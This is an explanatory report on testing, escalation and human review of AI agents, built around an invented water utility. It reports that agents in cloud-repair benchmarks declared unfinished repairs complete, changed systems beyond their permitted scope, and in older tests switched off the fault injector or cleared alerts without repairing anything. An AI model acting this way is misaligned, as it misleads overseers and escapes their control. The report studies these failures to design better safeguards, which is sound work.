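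| Limited live use | How equipment and staff respond | Rare events, other sites and other seasons | An unsafe command reaches a pump, or errors exceed the agreed limit |
| Wider use | Differences between sites, and faults they share | Events rarer than the operating record can cover | The same serious error at two sites, or clearly worse results at one |

After a stop, the utility finds the cause, corrects the system and repeats the earlier stages. It should write down the limits in advance, as with the ratings for delegation.

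### Historical replay

In a replay, testers feed the AI old readings and compare its decisions with what happened. One year of records from the invented utility contains 438,000 pump commands, enough to find common errors without spending much money. The testers have to remove anything staff wrote after the event, because a repair note such as "burst main on Mill Street" would reveal the answer to the AI.

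An AI can also reach the right answer without good grounds. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays snapshots of cloud failures and tests whether agents name the right fault and gather the evidence needed to diagnose it soundly. According to Fu and colleagues, accuracy on this test was 76%, but agents gathered all the required evidence in only 38% of investigations. An agent that guesses the usual cause will do well on replays of typical failures but will misdiagnose those with unusual causes.

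The main weakness of replay is that recorded data cannot show the effects of actions that nobody took, such as how a tank's level would have changed if the AI had started a pump that the operator left off. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object to snapshots for a similar reason, since people investigating a real fault try things and watch how the system reacts.

### Simulation with injected faults

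In an afternoon, a simulator can produce stuck valves and failed pumps that a utility might otherwise see once in ten years. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions that the agents could not bypass. Each of the 20 scenarios had one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leak or a biased sensor. The study combined four small language models with five ways of checking the agents' commands, in 500 runs.

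Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the main comparison, three of the models cut this to between five and eight, depending on how their commands were checked. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 shutdowns with only a basic check that its commands were valid, and 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed them.

One of the errors shows why testers need to simulate consequences. A drum that collects liquid was leaking, and an agent lowered the drum's target level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant shut down at minute 23 of the simulation instead of minute 46. The command was valid and within the permitted range, so checking its format could not have caught the mistake.

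The simulated clock stopped while the agents worked, which made the slower ones look better than they would in a real plant. A decision took between 8 and 405 seconds on average, depending on the model and the checks. After one of the pump failures, an unattended plant shuts down in just under seven minutes, so the slowest combination would have had only a few seconds left to act. A utility testing such agents should let the simulated clock run while they decide.

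Testers should also make the AI's tools fail. *AgentCheck* (2026) notes that several well-known tests measure agents only with tools that work properly, while newer ones inject timeouts and invalid outputs. At the water utility, for example, testers could make a pressure query time out or return yesterday's value.

Agents can also exploit a badly designed test. Clark and colleagues found that in two earlier tests of cloud repair, an agent could find the program that injected the fault and switch it off. In one of those tests, a routine that kept restarting components could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without repairing the fault.

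### Diagnosis and repair of cloud outages

Computing services are easier to copy than a power plant, so researchers can test agents on live systems instead of simulated ones. Clark and colleagues created 90 failures and ran each agent three times on each. Agents found the cause in 38% to 73% of runs and repaired the fault in 40% to 79%, depending on the agent and on whether unrelated disturbances were present.

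Much of the agents' success came on familiar problems. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from older tests but only 28% of the new kinds of failure. When a disk produced intermittent read errors, agents blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. They also tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, even if it was a harmless disturbance. After a wrong diagnosis, the repair still worked in 22% to 62% of cases, so a successful repair is limited evidence that an agent understood the fault.

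Fu and colleagues used newer models and a stricter standard. They planted 20 faults or combinations of faults in three business applications and ran ten models 3,000 times in total, with an hour for each run. An agent passed only if three conditions held:

- the service stayed within its limits for speed and errors under continuing traffic;
- the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger;
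- the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the other models passed between 26% and 44%. Fu and colleagues sorted the 1,948 failed runs by type of failure, and a run could have more than one type. In 809 runs, the original fault or its damage remained. In 782, the repair did not last. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits, and in 448 it changed something it had no permission to change.

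Agents often reported that they had finished when they had not. In tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 runs and declared 549 of these complete. Fu and colleagues also built a variant in which an outside process brought the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. A utility's testers should therefore watch the tank level for a while after the AI reports that a pump is running.

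Both of these tests gave agents one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 overlapping faults over an hour, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes. It compared ten methods, most of them with two inexpensive models. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, with most of its points coming from grouping alerts and locating faults, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. A set of fixed rules without any language model came second. The pace was deliberately harsher than in normal operation, and stronger models might do better. But the result suggests that a utility should test its AI on several simultaneous faults, as might occur on a storm night.

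Tian and colleagues also compared each method with doing nothing. One retrieval-based method left users with 50% more disruption than doing nothing when it ran on the model Kimi K2.5, but about 6% less when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Without that comparison, testers could fail to notice that a system makes disruption worse.

### Why an average can hide the worst errors

Suppose one pump scheduler makes 100 errors in 10,000 commands, and each wastes $10 of electricity. A second makes one error in 10,000 commands, which empties the tank and costs $500,000. The second has a higher success rate, 99.99% against 99%, but causes 500 times the financial loss.

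Subrahmanyam and Choudhary found a similar pattern in grid restoration. They ran five small open language models through a total of 78,750 episodes. On the main 800 cases, every model had a median regret of zero, so it matched the best known plan in at least half of its episodes. Mean regret was low, between 0.08 and 0.15. But in the worst 5% of episodes, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model on this measure and 1.00 for two others, which is no better than leaving the power off. Software that checked the electrical effects of each action blocked 15,706 proposals, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. When the information was noisy, two conventional methods had lower mean regret than any language model.

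A utility should therefore set a separate limit for severe errors and apply the rule of three to them alone. It should also search deliberately for dangerous cases, because a random sample will contain few. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such a search by asking them to find pairs of equipment failures that would overload a grid.

### Why testers should repeat the same case

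Two agents can both average 50% on a test when one always solves the same half of the cases and the other solves every case half of the time. An operator can keep the first agent away from the cases it fails, but the second may fail on any case. Testers have to run each case several times to tell the two apart.

Fu and colleagues ran most models 15 times on each task, across several effort settings. From the success rates, they calculated the chance that three or five runs of the same task would all succeed:

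| Model | One run | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 41% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 15% | 9% |

If GPT-6 Astra had a 59% chance of passing each run on every task, it would pass five runs in a row only 7% of the time. The actual figure is higher because it passed every run on three tasks and none on four. A utility could let a model like this handle the three tasks it always passed and keep it away from the four it always failed, but the remaining tasks need more work. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so readers cannot tell which recoveries were reliable and which were lucky.

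### Running in parallel without effect

In the third stage, the AI receives live readings and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out. The operators work as before, and the testers compare the operators' decisions with the AI's. This exposes problems that tidy test data leaves out, such as missing readings, late data and a recently replaced gauge. The testers also see how often the AI raises false alarms under real operating conditions.

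When the AI and an operator disagree, either could be wrong, so a reviewer should judge each case without knowing which decision came from the AI. If they disagree on 5% of the 1,200 daily pump commands, the reviewer will have 60 cases a day, which would take five hours at five minutes each. The reviewer should also check a sample of the cases where the AI and the operator agree, since both can be wrong.

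At 1,200 commands a day, 30,000 clean trials take 25 days. But successive commands for the same tank are closely related, so they provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would, and 25 days cover only part of one season. At 100 work orders a day, the same number of trials would take 300 days. Even if the AI caught all ten bursts in a full year of parallel running, it could still miss a quarter of future bursts, so simulation results remain important.

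### Limited and wider live use

Live use should begin where a mistake does little harm. The utility could let the AI schedule one pump during the day, with a full tank and the old controller ready to take over. For the first time, the AI's commands will affect the readings it receives next. Staff may also change their habits, for instance by looking at the pressure display less often.

The utility can calculate a stopping rule in advance. If the true error rate were the promised 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more errors in the first 1,000 commands would be about 0.5%. Two errors are therefore strong evidence that the rate is higher than promised, and the utility should stop. It should also stop after one error on any command that could empty the tank.

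Expansion should go site by site, with enough time between steps for slow problems to appear, such as extra wear on a pump that starts too often. Some sites should stay on the old system until the others have run the new one for a full year. Gradual expansion also limits the damage from a shared fault like the one in AWS's address software.

If the supplier updates the model after the rollout, the utility has to start testing again from the first stage. Replay and simulation are quick to repeat once the test cases exist, and a short parallel run can follow. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of every change to the model and let the utility keep the old version until the tests are finished. Performance can also drift even if the software hasn't changed, so the utility still has to monitor the AI in service.

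## Making the system stop and ask

Testing gives an error rate for a whole class of decisions, but it does not show which of tomorrow's 1,200 pump commands will be wrong. To catch some of those errors, the operator can have the system escalate, which means passing a decision to a person or another system instead of making it. The operator has to choose when the system should escalate, based on both how likely an error is and how serious the consequences would be.

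### When review costs less than acting alone

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, C the cost of a wrong action, R the cost of a review, and m the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is pC. If it escalates, the operator pays R every time and still suffers the missed errors, so the expected cost is R + pmC. Acting alone is cheaper only when

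p < R / (C(1 − m))

Suppose a wrong command at the invented utility could burst a main and cost $200,000, and a review costs $40 in operator time. If the reviewer misses nothing (m = 0), the threshold is 40/200,000, or 0.02%. If the reviewer misses half of the errors (m = 0.5), the threshold rises to 0.04% because the review prevents less damage, though it is no safer for the system to act alone.

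| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold if m = 0 | Threshold if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Review never pays | Review never pays |
| $400 | 10% | 20% |
| $20,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $200,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The basic comparison dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply it to language models, assuming a reviewer who is always right. They prove that expected cost grows with any constant bias in the system's estimate of its own accuracy. The system acts too often if it is overconfident and escalates too often if it is underconfident.

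The formula assumes that a reviewer never turns a right action into a wrong one. That is reasonable if the reviewer checks a proposal against the evidence, but not if the reviewer decides the case afresh. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers the second case, where a senior decision-maker is right with probability q. Leaving aside the cost of finishing the task, escalation is then worthwhile only if p exceeds (1 − q) + R/C. If the senior decision-maker is right 99% of the time, the threshold for the $200,000 error is 1.02%, about 50 times the threshold with a perfect checker.

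*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulates an imperfect reviewer. The study's classifier predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day, and it was right on 92.7% of test days. Sending the riskiest days to a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Review therefore improves overall accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the system on the cases they receive.

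### A fixed rule for severe actions

To apply a threshold of 0.02%, the system would have to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from a risk of one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the utility would need 15,000 error-free cases in which the system reported that level of confidence to show that its estimate was right. If the system issued ten commands a day that could burst a main, collecting that many cases would take about four years.

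Yu and colleagues had trouble with a much easier threshold. They assumed that the penalty for missing a warm day is 100 times the penalty for a review, so the classifier should act alone on a "safe" prediction only if the risk of error is below 1%. They trained a separate model to estimate that risk from 1,195 past cases, which they consider too few for such a low threshold. This model sent 44% of days to review. A simple rule based on the classifier's own confidence sent 31% and had a lower total penalty, although it was slightly worse at ranking days by risk.

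No current confidence estimate can be trusted to a few hundredths of a percent. For actions that could cause severe harm, the operator should therefore ignore the confidence score and use a fixed rule. The utility would list the commands that could burst a main or empty the tank, and ordinary software would hold each one until a person approved it. The old pump controller would keep the water moving in the meantime.

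Reviewing ten such commands a day at $40 each costs $146,000 a year. If fewer than one in 5,000 of them is wrong, the utility is paying more for review than the errors would cost, but it can't yet know whether the error rate is that low. It can spend less by narrowing the rule, for example to hours when the pressure is already high. Confidence scores are more useful for moderately costly errors. If an error costs $400 and the threshold for review is a 10% risk, the score only has to distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% risk.

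### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. If the model is well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Testers measure how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

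Calibration alone is not enough to decide which cases to escalate. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. Testers therefore also measure ranking, usually with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

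Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested both properties on 100 programming tasks. After an agent had finished a task, a second agent running the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
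| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, and a standard statistical correction improved calibration far more. Asking for estimates during the task did not help much either. Claude's estimates fell in 97% of runs as the work went on, but by nearly as much in failed runs as in successful ones.

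Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence for nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence followed its accuracy closely, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's had little relation to it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident when judging whether texts contained hallucinations. Because training tends to reward guessing, operators can reasonably assume a model is overconfident until they have measured it on their own cases.

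Models also differ in how readily they escalate at the same level of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task, told them how accurate such predictions usually are, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so often that the fitted value was above 100%. A utility that switches to a cheaper model in the same family may therefore get many more escalations or almost none.

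Giving GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and more time to reason raised its share of correct act-or-escalate choices from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, brought its share close to 100%, as long as the prompt contained the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic just as well, so the hard part is still getting a reliable value for p.

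Developers can train agents to estimate their own chance of failure better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence scores that matched the outcome of a task. In three simulated environments, AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of the gain came from simple cues, because a predictor given only how far the task had gone and how long the output was did as well or better in two of the three environments. The trained agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a score is therefore more useful for deciding whether to hand over a job at the start than for deciding whether to stop one halfway.

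### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model generates text in chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a model is about to write a valve number and gives 60% to 14, 30% to 41 and 10% to 17, the spread indicates doubt. Entropy summarises it:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For these three numbers, H is 0.90. If the model gave 90% to one valve and 5% to each of the others, H would be 0.39. Calculating H requires access to the probabilities, which some suppliers restrict. H also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, since a model may give similar probabilities to "burst" and "broken" while giving one pipe a probability near 100%.

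Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers requires only its output text. This works well for a valve number but badly for free text, where "the main has burst" and "there is a break in the pipe" look like different answers despite meaning the same thing.

Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used these steps:

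1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

If eight of ten answers give a burst main as the cause and the other two give a faulty gauge, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten give the same cause, it is zero. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. The models in that comparison, such as LLaMA 2, are now several generations old.

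Later results are much weaker. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 for standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4, depending on the test, mainly because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer. All the samples formed a single group in 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases, depending on the test. A measure that combined token probabilities across the samples did better on GPT-5.4, at 0.56 to 0.81. Trained classifiers that used both kinds of signal were the most dependable overall, but they need labelled examples of hallucinations from the operator's own work.

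### Errors that are confident and consistent

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated questioning misses by separating errors that stayed the same over 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for current models, improving them mainly removes the errors that are easiest to catch.

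*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that errors which persist when the question is rephrased are the hardest to detect by asking for uncertainty. It calls these errors confabulations, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary. An operator comparing detection products should check which errors the supplier means by the term.

A second, different model can help detect errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding signals from inside a second model. But different models can share a bias. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict whether programming tasks would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

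### What conformal calibration guarantees

Whatever score the operator uses, someone must choose the cut-off. Conformal calibration is a method for choosing it from past cases with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes that played no part in building the system.
2. Calculate the uncertainty score of each.
3. Sort the scores and place the cut-off at a rank that matches the risk the operator accepts.
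4. Apply that cut-off to new cases.

With 99 past cases and one new one, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. In its usual form, the method produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For an alarm, the set might be "burst main or faulty gauge", and a set with more than one answer is a good reason to escalate. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets are larger.

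The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new case is equally likely. A change of season, a new pump or an updated model can break this assumption. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, which could be 5% over the whole year but far higher on storm nights.

Operators also need to know which probability the guarantee limits. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system both answers and is wrong from the error rate among the answers it gives. If a system acts on 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of those wrong, the first figure is 4% and the second is 40%. A utility that lets the system act without review should ask for a limit on the second, which is the kind of guarantee that *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*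 (2026) aims to provide.

A strict limit can leave the system with little to do. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that a system must decline:

minimum share declined = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the model's ordinary error rate and α is the highest rate the operator will accept. Cutting errors from 30% to 10% means declining at least 22% of cases if the score identifies errors perfectly, and more with real scores. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tried several error limits on eight tests. With a 20% limit, the system could act on part of every test, but with a 5% limit it found a valid cut-off only for school mathematics problems and declined everything in the other seven tests. A 5% limit is still 250 times the threshold for the $200,000 error.

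### Planning a recovery with a model that can abstain

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these ideas to plan how to restore a computer network after a cyberattack, one action at a time. In the paper, an action counts as hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected time to recovery. This definition is broad because it includes useless actions that are not based on a false statement.

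For each step of the plan, the system goes through a loop:

1. **Candidates:** a language model proposes three possible actions.
2. **Lookahead:** the same model predicts how much time the recovery would still need after each one.
3. **Consistency test:** software calculates how closely the three predictions agree.
4. **Choice or abstention:** if they agree closely enough, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains.
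5. **Outside feedback:** after abstaining, the system gets an assessment of the action it would have chosen, for example from an expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the network. This goes into the prompt, and the model proposes three new actions.

The consistency score is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where N is the number of candidates, Tᵢ the predicted remaining time for each, T̄ their average, and β a constant set to 0.9. Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 give a score of 0.55. The system abstains at 0.9 or below, so it would ask for feedback here. The test is strict, because even predictions of 11, 11 and 12 score only 0.82.

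To set the cut-off, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates from which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action. They applied conformal calibration, which puts the cut-off at about the 96th lowest consistency score. A new hallucinated case drawn independently from the same distribution has at most a 5% chance of passing.

This limits the share of hallucinated proposals that pass, but hallucinations can make up a larger share of approved actions. Suppose 5% of hallucinated proposals and 60% of sound ones pass. If 20% of all proposals are hallucinated, about 2% of approved actions will be too. If the system meets an incident it understands badly and 90% of its proposals are hallucinated, that share rises to about 43%. The loop also gives errors more than one chance to pass. If it produces three independent hallucinated proposals, the chance that at least one passes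 is about 14%.

The experiments covered 25 incidents from four public data sets. The system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger general-purpose models, needed 16.21. These figures leave out the time spent waiting for feedback. Switching off abstention raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. Switching off both lookahead and learning from feedback raised the number of actions from 12 to 21.

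The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. That would be acceptable if a virtual network supplied the feedback, but disruptive if each request woke an engineer. The results support abstention as a way to reduce errors in advice to a security team, which is the system's intended role. They give weaker support for letting the system act alone, because one model produces both the proposals and the predictions. If all three predictions repeat the same error about the incident, they will agree and the wrong action will pass.

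### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where the operator needs them most. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it resolved only about 10%. It tended to give higher estimates for the problems it went on to solve, so the estimates were still of some use for ranking problems, though they were far too high.

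Yu and colleagues moved their river classifier to ten other stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The rule based on the classifier's confidence still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. They had also built a gate that measures how far each day's readings are from the training data and ignores confidence. It sent every day at every station to review.

That is a safe response for the first weeks at a new site if there are enough reviewers. It does not help decide which cases matter most, so the operator still has to collect local data and recalibrate. Such a gate also misses changes that leave the readings looking normal. If the utility opens a new connecting pipe, a familiar pressure may correspond to a different flow, and the reading would not trigger the gate.

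### Too many escalations

A cautious cut-off can make reviewers less careful by sending them too many false alarms. Suppose 12 of the utility's 1,200 daily pump commands are wrong, and a detector catches 60% of them while flagging 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers then receive about 126 cases a day, of which about seven are real errors. When about 17 of every 18 cases turn out to be fine, many people will start approving them without reading them.

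The formula at the start of this section treats m, the share of errors that reviewers miss, as a constant. In practice, m depends on how many cases the system sends them. If reviewers miss half of the errors among 126 cases, they stop three or four errors a day. A stricter cut-off might flag only 40% of the errors and 3% of the sound commands, or about 40 cases. If reviewers then miss one error in ten, they stop more than four a day, so the utility is slightly safer with about a third as many cases to review.

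The utility can therefore start from the number of cases its staff can read properly and choose those with the largest expected saving from review, p(1 − m)C − R. Yu and colleagues prove for a similar formula that this choice gives the lowest total cost. Staff review commands under the fixed rule first, whatever their expected saving. If these commands alone fill the reviewers' day, the AI controls too many dangerous commands, and the utility should return some of them to the operators or the old controller.

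## Organising human review that catches errors

A fixed rule or a confidence score can put a dangerous command in front of a person, but a mistake still goes through if that person approves it without checking. To catch errors, a reviewer needs:

- enough time to look at the evidence, which might mean two minutes to compare a valve number with the register, or ten to trace a drop in pressure;
- information that does not come from the AI, because someone who reads only the agent's summary of "3.1 bar" cannot discover that the gauge shows 2.1;
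- competence in the task itself, since a person who has never scheduled pumps cannot tell whether a schedule will empty the tank;
- authority to refuse, which Michigan's collections staff lacked when wrongly accused people phoned them;
- few enough cases to keep reading each one properly.

Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the AI's output. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on the number of completed work orders has a reason to approve them.

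### Automation bias in experiments

Even reviewers who have all of this can be too ready to agree with the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among users of software that supports medical decisions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, such as closing the wrong valve because the AI named it, or to miss a problem the system did not point out, such as a burst main whose alarm the AI ranked too low. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), where people monitoring a simulated flight with a very reliable aid did worse than people with no aid.

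Training does not remove automation bias. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the group given error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

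That average probably understates the effect of a wrong suggestion. Only half of the cases contained errors, and only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice.

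Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
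|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

AI advice can still improve decisions overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

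The sources had a mixed effect. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Still, a utility should not assume that a link to a pump manual makes a wrong recommendation easier to spot.

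### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved language models.

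Later medical research suggests the same. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

Reviewers can lower the overall result because they also reject correct output. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of sound decisions that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is

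e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if f, the share of sound decisions that reviewers spoil, is less than ec/(1 − e), where e is the AI's error rate and c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. With an error rate of 2% and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, f has to stay below about 1.2%, or one sound decision in 82. Above that rate, review does more harm than good if all errors are equally harmful. In a control room they often are not, because wrongly holding back a pump command for ten minutes may do almost no harm, while a wrong command could burst a main. An operator can therefore reasonably keep human review of dangerous actions even where the AI is more accurate on average.

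The reviewer's errors also have to differ from the AI's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. If an unusual combination of pressure readings misleads both the AI and the operator, the operator's check delays the decision without making it safer.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask their user for permission before each consequential step. People who receive dozens of such requests often stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

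A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 3% were bad. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced an ordinary request partway through each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

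Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each command and no person has to approve it. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts make it possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, they would have added about 16.

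Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer in charge of a live water supply. The result is strong evidence against asking people to approve a long stream of mostly harmless requests, but weaker evidence about a trained operator who sees ten serious requests a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

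Frequent permission requests also encourage people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate. People are mainly left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

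People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. People also cannot verify each decision in real time if the computer decides faster than they can and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

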